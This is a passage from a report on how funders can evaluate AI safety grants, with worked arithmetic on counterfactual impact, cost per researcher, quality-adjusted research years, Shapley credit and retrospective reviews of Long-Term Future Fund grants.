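The three-output answer is right only if the rescuer's money would otherwise have achieved nothing for safety. That might be true of a government with no other safety program or a donor who would have left the money in the bank, but it is less likely to be true of a specialist such as the LTFF. If the field is shorter of grantmakers than of money, as Coefficient's staff believe, the freed $1 million may go unspent for some time and produce fewer than eight outputs.

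Replacement funding can also come too late. A university can often keep a student on for a term while the professor applies elsewhere, but a nonprofit that can't pay salaries may lose its researchers within weeks, and a new grant six months later won't bring them all back. The evaluator should therefore ask whether someone would have filled the gap and how long that would have taken.

### The AI Safety Camp study

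AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small project teams with a mentor for a few weeks. In 2024 its organizers commissioned Arb Research to assess the camp's results. Arb considered new safety researchers the most important result and set out to estimate the cost of producing each one. The method has weaknesses that are easy to see, but it is simple enough for other funders to copy.

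Arb looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety beforehand and at least one thing afterward, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety without help. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

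Arb also surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, about 10% of those who had attended. Four people called the camp pivotal in starting alignment work, and eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The four are 16.7% of respondents, but people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a survey. If the camp changed nobody's career among those who didn't reply, the rate falls to four out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb estimated the true rate at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

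For the cost, it used the organizers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants:

| Annual budget | Cost per new researcher at 5% | Cost per new researcher at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's main estimate was that the camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new safety researcher. Arb compared this with the LTFF's grants for people learning to do safety research, which averaged $53,000 a year. Even if every grant had produced a safety researcher who would otherwise never have joined the field, the camp would have cost about the same or less per person.

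The range should be wider, because with eight successes among 101 people, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The choice of whom to count matters more. If we count all 21 people who published for the first time, a $60,000 camp costs about $2,900 per researcher. At the lowest survey rate, a $300,000 camp costs about $187,000 per researcher.

The calculation also combines a proposed budget for future camps with career data from past ones. The camp had grown from 32 participants at the fourth edition to 130 at the ninth, and a larger, less selective camp might lead a smaller share of its participants into alignment careers. An evaluation of past grants should compare what the camp spent with what the participants it spent that money on went on to do.

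The camp's budget omits the participants' unpaid time. If 100 people each gave 80 hours worth $25 an hour, that would add $200,000 a year. Follow-up projects raised about $600,000 from other funders, and Arb lists this money among the camp's effects. The grants show that those funders thought the projects promising, but a cost calculation should count them as an additional expense.

Arb disclosed that the camp paid for the study and that Gavin Leech, an Arb co-founder, was among the former participants who called the camp pivotal. Tracking people's publications made the result less dependent on the survey, and Arb used the cautious figure of eight instead of 21. Readers who distrust the conclusion can redo the arithmetic with other assumptions, which is a good reason for any evaluator to publish the inputs.

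The study does not measure quality, because Arb thought the value of safety research was too difficult to assess. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to work at Redwood, but someone who wrote one minor paper and then left the field could have passed the same publication test. Arb also had no comparison group. The camp's unsuccessful applicants would have been a useful one, since some of them must also have published for the first time in the following years.

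### The quality-adjusted research year

The Center for AI Safety commissioned a set of cost models that try to include quality by measuring benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work that a research scientist of average ability does now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail). The definition also requires the scientist to stay in AI. Work that differs from this standard counts for more or less than one QARY per year.

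For each participant in a program, the model adds up a career of up to 60 years:

QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) × *r*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × *v*(*t*) × *q*(*t*) d*t*

- *s* is the value of an hour of this person's work relative to a research scientist's, and *a* is their ability relative to the average.
- *h* is the share of a full working year they spend on research.
- *r* is the relevance of their topic, where adversarial robustness is 1.
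- *p* is their productivity relative to its peak.
- *v* is the value of research in year *t* relative to research today.
- *q* is the chance that they are still in AI.

The evaluator calculates this figure with and without the program, and the difference is the benefit. In the project's simplest example for professional researchers, a $100,000 program reaches 100 scientists. It raises the average relevance of their work from 0 to 0.01 for 60 years, and every other factor is 1. Each scientist produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs, so the program produces 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

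The total of 60 QARYs depends on the program raising relevance to 0.01. If it raised relevance to only 0.001, it would produce six QARYs. The example also counts research in 2086 the same as research today, while the full models discount research by 20% for each year of delay. At that rate, 60 years of research are worth about 4.5 years of research today, and the program's total drops from 60 QARYs to about 4.5.

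The full models gave these results for student programs and for two hypothetical grants to individuals:

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
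| A summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

In this table, a scientist is almost five times as cost-effective as a doctoral student. That ratio depends on the relative value of their time, because in the models an hour of a doctoral student's work is worth a tenth of a scientist's. If it were worth half as much as a scientist's, the student would produce 43.5 QARYs, or 174 per $1 million, and the two would be about equally cost-effective. The ratio alone is therefore a weak reason for a funder to prefer nonprofits, which employ more full-time researchers. A professor's hour is also worth ten times a scientist's in the models, which favors programs that attract professors.

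The costs in these models are mostly budget figures, so they are fairly reliable. The values given to abilities, topics and types of researcher are guesses by the Center's staff and people who run such programs. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* states, "Most assumptions are imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". Its modelers hadn't discussed the Atlas Fellowship figures with that program's main organizers.

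The 20% discount is also disputable. The argument for it is that new research topics tend to grow exponentially, so early work has the most influence and the least competition. The modelers thought even 30% was plausible. Others argue that the best safety research will require studying more advanced models, which would make later work more valuable. The student group ranks first among the four student programs at a very high discount rate and tied for last at a very low one.

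QARYs are most useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two grantmakers who rank a university group differently can compare their inputs and may find that they disagree only about the value of a student's hour. In a retrospective evaluation, they can also replace some guesses with facts, such as how many participants stayed in the field and what they worked on, though the values for ability and relevance will remain matters of judgment.

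### Splitting credit among funders

One alumnus told MATS in its 2024 survey that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. In Arb's survey, former participants listed Apollo among the projects they had pursued with people from AI Safety Camp. Both may be right, since a new organization can need several things at once, but evaluators should divide the credit for Apollo among its contributors rather than give each program full credit.

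Evaluators can divide credit between funders in several ways. Suppose Funder A gives a project $300,000 and Funder B gives $100,000, and the project produces 10 outputs. It would have produced six with A's money alone and two with B's alone.

| Method | Funder A | Funder B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to money | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| What the project would lose without this funder | 8 | 4 | 12 |
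| Shapley value | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Dividing credit in proportion to funding is easy, and the shares always add up to the total, but this method doesn't account for who made the project possible. OpenAI would get about a fifth of the credit for the first round of The Alignment Project because it supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million. That share would be too large if the other funders would have replaced OpenAI's money, and too small if OpenAI's participation persuaded others to join.

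The second row shows each funder's counterfactual impact, given that the other funder took part. It totals 12 because some outputs required both grants, and each funder counts those in full.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting by averaging what each funder adds over every order in which the funders could have joined. If A joins first, it adds six outputs and B then adds four. If B joins first, it adds two and A then adds eight. A's average is (6 + 8) / 2 = 7, and B's is (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.

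The Shapley value is a good way to add up results across many funders, but it can mislead a funder who is deciding whether to give. Suppose two funders support a project that produces 10 outputs, and either would have paid for all of it alone. The Shapley value credits each funder with five outputs. But if one had withdrawn, the project would still have produced all 10, and that funder's money could have gone elsewhere. When deciding, each funder needs to know that its grant adds nothing to this project if the other gives. The two funders also need to talk to each other, because if both withdraw for this reason, the project gets no money.

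A university can count as one of the funders. If a philanthropist pays a student and the university pays the supervisor, and the project needs both, each gets half the Shapley credit however much each contributed. The method becomes laborious as more funders join. For a project that all five funders in the joint call supported, the evaluator would need to estimate the results for 31 combinations of funders, 30 of which never happened. It makes sense to combine the small contributors and calculate shares for the two or three whose withdrawal could have stopped the work.

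### Asking grantees what they would have done

All these calculations need an estimate of what would have happened without the money, and the usual way to get one is to ask the grantee. Grantees know things nobody else does, such as which job offers they had, but they also know which answer the funder hopes to hear. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, asked applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", so few applicants will say they plan to do the work anyway.

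The MATS survey questioned alumni of its first four programs after the event, and 72 of them (46%) replied. According to MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Only 68% of respondents had published alignment research, so the figure presumably means 78% of those 49 or so people, which is about 38. If none of the alumni who didn't reply published because of MATS, those 38 would be only about 24% of all alumni of the four programs.

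"Possibly" and "probably" are very different answers, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people gave each. Suppose "possibly" means a 30% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 75%. The program would deserve credit for between about 11 of the 38 publications, if everyone had answered "possibly", and about 29, if everyone had answered "probably". It would be better to ask respondents for a percentage.

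Some publications would have appeared anyway, only later. In the survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Another 8% said MATS had made the quality of their work "much higher". An evaluator should record papers that a program sped up or improved separately from papers that would not have been written without it.

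Answers that go against the respondent's interest deserve more trust. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend, although admitting this might encourage MATS to pay future fellows less. These alumni valued the mentors and other fellows most. A donor who paid only for stipends, which were $4,800 a month in summer 2023, would therefore have changed fewer careers than one who paid for something the program couldn't have run without. A few alumni also volunteered that they would have learned more engineering elsewhere, or that the program had made them feel less at home in the field.

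Even an honest grantee may not know what they would have done without the grant. Someone who became a safety researcher after a fellowship will find it hard to imagine another route, though many of their colleagues took one. The evaluator can make the question easier by asking about facts, such as what other offers the grantee had, which other funders they had applied to and what those funders decided, and what they worked on while waiting for the funder's decision. If possible, the funder should ask these questions before it decides, keep the answers, and check them against what happened to the applicants it rejected.

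Applicants who narrowly missed a place are often the best evidence available. If they publish almost as much as those who narrowly got one, the program did little to increase publication, even if its alumni believe otherwise. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would make the comparison fairer. But the comparison needs a lot of people. With 50 in each group, and publication rates of 60% and 45%, the difference of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points.

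There are too few organizations for such comparisons, so the evaluator has to look for records. A nonprofit's director has an incentive to say the group would have closed without the grant, and its cash reserves and letters from other donors can show whether that was likely. A professor has an incentive to say the grant redirected the lab toward safety, which the evaluator can check against the lab's earlier papers and the proposals it was already sending to other funders.

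## Comparing a university group with an independent one

Once a funder knows each group's full cost and has estimated what each would have produced anyway, comparing the two takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing two groups worth comparing is harder, as is finding out how much the answer depends on numbers nobody can observe.

### Matching the groups

The evaluator should match the groups on research area, age, budget and purpose. Groups in the same area can draw citations from the same pool of papers, and the same labs might use their work. A new group spends much of its first year hiring, so it looks unproductive beside an established one. Comparing each group's first two years doesn't solve this, because the field is growing so fast that the groups would have started under different conditions. Budget matters because returns can diminish with more money, so a large group may achieve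 less per dollar than a small one of equal quality. Purpose matters because the same measure can't sensibly be used for a grant to test models confidentially and a grant to interest machine learning professors in safety.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research both in its own laboratories and at universities, so the two can be compared on a much larger scale than AI safety would allow. Zheng, Yang and colleagues examined 1,594 in-house projects and 97,054 outside grants from 2009 to 2019 in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*. In the raw figures, the outside grants, mostly to universities, produced more papers and citations per dollar. They also usually did at least as well on citations in clinical articles, a sign that research had influenced work on treating patients.

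Zheng and colleagues then controlled for topic and for the investigators' records. They also paired each in-house project with the outside project most like it in topic, earlier publications and earlier collaborations. The outside grants still led on papers and citations per dollar, but the in-house labs now led on clinical citations. When they raised overhead costs by 30% to allow for what universities pay from their own funds, the outside grants' lead on papers and citations shrank but didn't disappear.

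These results show that matching can change a ranking and that, even with nearly 100,000 grants, the better institution depended on the measure. We can't conclude from them which kind of alignment group is better value, because government laboratories are not independent nonprofits.

Matching on earlier achievements is important because funders choose people who are already doing well. MIT News describes a study of 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute began supporting between 1993 and 1995. The researchers compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and 92 holders of a selective NIH grant. If the researchers had used average scientists instead, they would have attributed success to the institute's money that its grantees might have had anyway.

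A safety funder with only one university group and one independent group to compare can often get a closer match by looking at a single project from each, on the same topic and over the same period. If one group proves theorems and the other tests models for labs, the funder should judge each against its own purpose rather than rank them.

The results should list student training separately from research. In *University vs. Research Institute*, Dusdal, Powell and colleagues describe a division of labor in German science, where universities specialize in advanced teaching based on research and independent institutes concentrate on research itself. A university alignment group produces both papers and trained people, often from the same hours of work, so any split of its costs between the two would be arbitrary. The evaluator can report each group's costs undivided, along with how many people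 it trained and how many of them now work on safety. The same rule should cover a nonprofit's interns and fellows.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A university group and an independent group of about the same age worked on similar problems over the same three years, with these results:

| | University group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost | $3 million | $4 million |
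| Paid by this funder | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Papers (fractional) | 12 | 5 |
| Average normalized citation score | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Total citation score (papers × average) | 16.8 | 10 |
| Confirmed lab uses | 1 | 3 |

The university group's total of 16.8 means that its papers together received as many citations as 16.8 average papers from the same field and year. Per $1 million of full cost, the university group received as many citations as 5.6 average papers, and the independent group as many as 2.5. The independent group had more lab use for its cost, with 0.75 uses per $1 million compared with 0.33 for the university group.

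Those are average costs. For the marginal ones, suppose 25% of the university group's output depended on the grant, compared with 80% of the independent group's, after allowing for what other funders would have done with their money. The citation figures become:

university group: (16.8 × 0.25) / 1.5 = 2.8 per $1 million

independent group: (10 × 0.80) / 3 = 2.7 per $1 million

The same calculation for lab use gives about 0.17 for the university group and 0.8 for the independent group. These calculations almost eliminate the university group's large lead on citations and increase the independent group's lead on lab use.

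To choose between the groups, the funder has to decide how much a lab use is worth. Let *w* be the value of one lab use, measured in average papers. The groups tie when their combined totals are equal:

average cost: 5.6 + 0.33*w* = 2.5 + 0.75*w*, so *w* ≈ 7.4

marginal cost: 2.8 + 0.17*w* = 2.7 + 0.8*w*, so *w* ≈ 0.2

(The second answer uses unrounded figures.) On average cost, the university group does better unless the funder values a lab use at more than about 7.4 average papers. On marginal cost, the independent group does better if a lab use is worth at least a quarter of an average paper.

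But the 25% was a guess. If half of the university group's output depended on the grant, its marginal figures would double to 5.6 and 0.33, and the two groups would tie if a lab use were worth about 6.3 average papers. They would tie at 1.2 papers if the share were 30%, and at 3.4 if it were 40%. A funder who values a lab use at three average papers would prefer the independent group at 30% and the university group at 40%, and few evaluators could confidently say which percentage was right.

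Errors in the citation data matter much less. Raising the university group's average score from 1.4 to 1.5 moves the marginal tie only from 0.2 to 0.5. The evaluator should spend less time refining citation scores and more time finding out what the professor would have done without the money.

Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, so a professor who loses a safety grant may be unable to replace it without changing subject. But a university that receives money for a permanent post in AI safety might spend it on whatever its professors were going to do anyway and relabel the results. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, raised this concern about endowed professorships but not about funding a specific project under a named professor. An endowed professorship therefore probably deserves a lower percentage than a project grant.

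The lab-use figures are also based on only four uses. If both groups earned lab uses at the same rate per dollar of full cost, the independent group would get at least three of the four about 43% of the time. One more use for the university group would raise the point at which the two groups tie on average cost from 7.4 to about 37.

### How much to count work on nearby problems

The example treats every paper as fully relevant, but a university group may write many papers on related subjects, such as making image classifiers more robust. Gavin Leech, the Arb co-founder, argued for the value of this kind of work in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Leech was a doctoral student at the time and disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

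Leech's argument relies on two overlaps. Some research that makes AI more capable also makes today's systems safer, and some research on the safety of today's systems will help control much more advanced ones. Academia is so large that even small overlaps could add up to a contribution comparable to that of the dedicated safety field. Leech expressed the relevant share of academic AI research as:

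relevant share = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

- *C* is the share of AI research that aims to increase capabilities.
- *S* is the share that aims at short-term safety.
- *CS* is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety.
- *SL* is the share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety.

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If the number was 90,000, and *C* is 80%, *S* 5%, *CS* 5% and *SL* 10% (all invented percentages), the relevant share is 0.9%, equivalent to 810 researchers. Leech assumed that adjacent academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem, and deliberately set this discount very high. Applying it leaves the equivalent of 162 dedicated researchers. In one of the headcounts Leech used, about 110 researchers in the dedicated field published in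 2019.

Leech was confident that academia's contribution was notable, but not confident in any particular estimate of it. The model left out several advantages of universities, including senior researchers who can supervise others, influence on policy and access to government money. It also left out possible harms, such as short-term work crowding out long-term work.

Several commenters wanted a larger discount. Buck Shlegeris, who later led Redwood, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. Shlegeris thought alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else are unlikely to help much with its core problems. He guessed that the dedicated field had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented figures above, academia's work would then equal that of 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of about 94%. Another commenter thought not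 having the right goal might reduce the useful work by only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%.

Shlegeris also objected that Leech listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, but named two from the dedicated field in 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were examples that happened to be at hand, not a systematic count. Without such a count, Leech's argument rests mainly on the size of academia and the guessed overlaps.

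Another objection was that general research helps less as a field grows and branches out, unless alignment becomes one of its focuses. Alignment has begun to become one. In the conference data described earlier, the dedicated organizations and funders that the study tracked had supported five of nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of 954 in 2026. This fits Leech's prediction that academia would do much more safety work, although counting papers doesn't show how valuable they are. It also weakens the case for funding more academic-style research. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* suggests that such research will become less neglected, in which case each additional grant would probably add less.

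This doesn't justify an 80% discount for every university group. Leech counted CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as part of the dedicated field and applied the discount only to other academics. An evaluator should likewise discount a paper based on its subject, not its authors' employer.

Suppose five of the university group's 12 papers are directly about alignment and seven are on nearby problems, while all of the independent group's papers are about alignment. Applying Leech's 80% discount to the seven nearby papers lowers the university group's average-cost citation figure from 5.6 to 3.0 per $1 million, still above the independent group's 2.5. A 94% discount lowers it to 2.5, level with the independent group. Evaluators who agree on every cost and citation could therefore still disagree about which group did better if they use different discounts.

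### Whether the same person would do more in a nonprofit

Some funders expect more from a researcher in a nonprofit than from the same person in a university. PabloAMC (2022), in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, argued for making safety a respected academic field, partly because publishing forces people to find concrete solutions to concrete problems. Byrnes replied that academia suits some projects and people. However, Byrnes strongly expected a given person to usually achieve more as a nonprofit employee than as a graduate student, and more as a nonprofit's technical co-founder than as a professor.

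Byrnes's examples included research by Chris Olah and colleagues on the internal workings of neural networks. Olah's team was at OpenAI and then Anthropic, so the example is better evidence for companies than for nonprofits. Jaime Sevilla, who co-founded Epoch AI, pointed out that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Sevilla still shared Byrnes's intuition about individuals.

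The case for nonprofits is mainly about academics' incentives and their distance from the labs. Simon Skade, another participant in the debate, argued that the need to publish pushes academics toward current systems and problems they can solve quickly. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by a former doctoral student in Germany, adds that academics often don't know which problems are urgent at the labs. The former student regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, but considered this only a moderate problem for the field. An academic can show that a method works on a small model and leave the larger test to someone with more computing power.

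Universities may be better at teaching people to choose research problems. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that an experienced mentor can quickly steer a student away from an idea that would otherwise take six months to test. Doctoral students also get three to five years of fairly secure funding, often with considerable freedom. Nonprofits such as Redwood, Apollo and METR often have preset research agendas and junior staff with less experience of mentoring. The post mainly reflects the views of Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, which makes its criticism of nonprofits more credible, though Gleave also enjoyed earning a doctorate.

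Gleave and colleagues concede that a doctorate does little to teach people to judge whether a project matters for safety. They also estimate that it takes around five years to learn to lead research, so the benefits come too late if transformative AI arrives sooner. The former doctoral student accepts that having a great mentor matters more than the type of institution. The two sides disagree mainly about which setting is more likely to provide one.

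The comparison also depends on the kind of research. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study about research with human participants, a policy manager at a nonprofit described paying for student fellowships at universities. The study links this to a wider view that universities provide ethical oversight and neutrality. Another participant suspected the safety community of prejudice against academic work, which is a reason to check whether a university group's low score reflects its papers or bias against its affiliation.

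Even if people are less productive at universities, they may add more to the field there. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* observes that a student interested in safety may take a place that would have gone to someone working on another topic, whereas a safety nonprofit would probably have hired another safety researcher. Suppose a nonprofit's new employee writes four useful papers and the runner-up would have written three. Hiring the first person adds one paper, ignoring whatever the runner-up does instead. A doctoral student who writes two useful papers adds both if nobody else would have used the place for safety.

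These arguments come mostly from people reflecting on their own careers, none of whom measured similar researchers in both settings. An evaluator could look at people who moved from one to the other, but most would also have become more senior, which could explain a change in their output. Until better evidence exists, the expectation that nonprofits make people more productive can help a funder decide about a new group with no record. The evaluator shouldn't add a bonus for nonprofits when comparing past work, because their output already reflects any such advantage.

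### Reporting the result

The evaluator should report each measure separately, with a range wherever it depends on a guess. For the invented groups, suppose that between 25% and 50% of the university group's output depended on the grant, and between 60% and 90% of the independent group's. Suppose also that the university group trained four people who now work on safety and the independent group trained one. Before any discount for relevance, the report would include:

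| Measure | University group | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per additional $1 million, in average papers | 2.8 to 5.6 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Lab uses per additional $1 million | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| People trained who now work on safety | 4 | 1 |

These ranges cover uncertainty about the grant's effect but not chance variation, so the report should also give the number of lab uses behind each rate. The independent group leads on lab use throughout the ranges, and the university group leads on citations in most cases.

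Combining the measures makes the result less clear. If a lab use is worth three average papers, the university group scores between 3.3 and 6.6 per $1 million and the independent group between 3.8 and 5.7. The independent group's range lies inside the university group's, so the combined score can't show which group was better value.

There is still a good case for a single score. A funder with one budget must eventually choose, and its choice implies a weight even if it doesn't state one. Anyone who prefers the independent group on the average-cost figures alone is treating one use by a lab as worth more than 7.4 average papers. Stating the weight lets colleagues challenge it and lets the funder apply it consistently to other grants. Donors want such numbers too. *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, whose title refers to a charity evaluator, asks for estimates such as how much $10 million to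 an organization would reduce the risk of extinction, and suggests that even rough ones would help.

A reader who sees only a final score can't tell which guess produced it. With the original percentages and a weight of three, the independent group scores 5.1 and the university group 3.3, which looks decisive. Changing 25% to 50% raises the university group's score to 6.6 and puts it ahead. Neither version counts the people the university group trained.

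Publishing the model behind a score helps only if readers can find its assumptions. In the quality-adjusted research year models described earlier, a scientist's work is worth about ten times a doctoral student's. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* searched the published files for that factor but found every ability setting equal to one. Someone comparing a university group with a nonprofit could have relied on the model's results without noticing its most important assumption.

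A funder that wants a single score should publish it beside the separate measures, along with the weight it used and the weight at which the groups tie. It should choose the weight before seeing the results, because someone who knows that the groups tie at 6.3 can pick 6 or 7 to get the winner they prefer.

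## Reviewing a whole set of past grants

The outcome of a single grant is weak evidence about a funder's judgment, because it depends partly on luck. Luck matters less across many grants, so a review of the whole set can show whether the funder chooses well and which kinds of grant it should make more often. Few AI safety funders have published such a review.

### Designing the review

The review begins before the funder pays anyone. Whoever recommends a grant should write down what they expect, with a probability and a date for each prediction, since people who know how a project ended tend to think they saw it coming. They should also estimate what would happen without the grant. With invented numbers, the record for a $250,000 grant to a professor who studies ways to monitor AI agents might look like this:

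| Prediction | With the grant | Without it | Check after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group publishes two papers on monitoring | 80% | 35% | 3 years |
| A second doctoral student starts work on safety | 50% | 15% | 3 years |
| A frontier lab documents its use of the method | 12% | 4% | 5 years |

The funder can later check its "without" estimates against what happened to the applicants it rejected.

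Outsiders can make such forecasts too. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes running the company's AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals open in July 2026. For each one, the forecaster estimated the chance that an outside body would take a costly, documented action based on the project's work by the end of 2028. Full funding of $50,000 raised the estimate for AI Safety Camp from 16% to 26%. For Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, $589,000 raised it only from 46% to 49%. A FutureSearch employee wrote the post, and the figures don't rank the projects because some of the 18 outcomes are much easier to achieve than others. In 2029, anyone can check the forecasts that match the amounts donors gave.

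The review should cover every grant or a random sample, because a funder that picks its own examples will favor the ones that went well. An LTFF manager once planned to evaluate old grants mainly when the same people applied again, which would have tended to miss grantees who gave up or no longer needed the fund. If the set includes both universities and independent groups, the evaluator should sample each separately. A random sample of 20 from 90 independent grants and 10 university grants has about a 10% chance of including no university grants.

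It is better to review grants twice than once, because the right time for a review depends on the work. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives grants in many fields, asked its first grantees for updates after one year and again after three. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* includes a team that had set out to write software for checking the design of drug trials. The team switched to AI safety research after the release of GPT-4, too late for the first update. Another grantee had promoted a new voting system in Seattle. The proposal lost to a rival reform that the city council had put on the ballot to compete with it, and the blog couldn't decide whether the grant was a success. Some grantees never replied, and for many the request had gone to a spam folder.

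An outside evaluator has less reason to excuse a funder's mistakes than the funder does, but needs time and access. Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that recommends funds to donors, assessed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) reports that the researchers spent an average of about 10 working days on each organization they evaluated, and could read the nearly complete case for only some of the fund's grants. Giving What We Can had also started the fund and written its publicity, though it stopped writing the publicity partway through the evaluation to reduce the conflict of interest. It found no clear reason to prefer either the fund or the LTFF, and recommended both. The assessment was mainly about how Longview chose its grants, partly because the fund was too new to have much of a record.

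### Twenty-three grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) comes closer to a full retrospective review. It covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee and contacted few people, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He then judged each grant against its own purpose:

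| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% if the six with unknown outcomes count as failures, or 65% of the remaining 17 if the evaluator drops them. Measured in dollars, the figures are 41% and 63%. Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, so the success rate for all 28 could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

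The true success rate is probably between 48% and 65%, at least for these 23 grants. Sempere at first leaned towards counting grants with no visible results as failures, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. However, people with good results have more reason to post them, so the unknown grants probably did worse on average than the others.

A web search also favors grantees with an audience. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, received $39,000, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos had led viewers to become researchers or donors. Someone who spent the same money learning mathematics before starting a doctorate would have left much less evidence online.

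The outcome categories don't measure how valuable a grant was. One reader pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the benefit. That may be why people drew opposite conclusions from it. Sempere found the success rate disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that results this good meant the fund was taking too little risk.

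Sempere shared his judgment of each grant with some of the fund's managers but published only two of those judgments. He worried that a public verdict would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if the verdict was wrong. This worry is more serious for a researcher working alone than for a university group, where one bad result matters less among a dozen projects. A funder can publish totals for all grantees, name the organizations that failed, and describe individuals' failures anonymously. It should tell applicants about this policy before they accept the money.

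### What the fund did next

The LTFF soon became harder to review. Asya Bergal, its departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Bergal had stopped requiring every grant to be public, believing this brought in better applications, and accepted that outsiders would learn less. In a report on 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues note that 52 grantees had asked the fund not to report on them publicly. An outsider repeating Sempere's exercise would have missed about 16% of the grants.

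Outsiders still examined individual grants. *Review of past grants* found no concrete result from a $100,000 grant for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. An LTFF manager replied that speculative advocacy of this kind had rarely worked, and agreed that the fund should publish more retrospective evaluations. The manager said the fund had commissioned some but was "unhappy with the results". The evaluators may have done poor work or reached unwelcome conclusions, and readers can't tell which without seeing the evaluations. A funder can avoid this suspicion by agreeing, before an evaluation starts, to publish it.

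The fund apparently never published a full review, but one of its managers looked up about 18 people who had received early-career grants and found at least 14 of them doing relevant work. The check took less than 20 minutes and had no comparison group. Since the fund had picked these people from a much larger pool of applicants, many would probably have found relevant work without the grants. In December 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* asked for donations on the grounds that few others served the same applicants. It acknowledged that a complete argument would require a closer look at the fund's marginal grants, cost-effectiveness estimates or direct comparisons with other options.

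The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in August 2026 that it was closing. By then it had made more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that its record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people, so a new team shouldn't inherit its name. A review of those grants would still be useful, because some of the same people continue to make grants elsewhere.

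### Judging a funder by its best grants

Manifund is a platform that gives experts budgets to make AI safety grants. In its 2026 appeal for donations, it used the logic of hits-based giving to argue that "a few successes can prove the value" of its grantmaking. It described six successes, including early grants to Apollo, Neuronpedia and the researcher who later founded Eleos AI.

If one grant produced more value than the whole program cost, the program was worthwhile even if every other grant achieved nothing. Counting failures could even be harmful, because a funder that wants a high success rate will choose projects that are likely to succeed and miss the rare ones that matter most. This argument assumes that the other grants did no serious harm and that someone can estimate the value of the best one.

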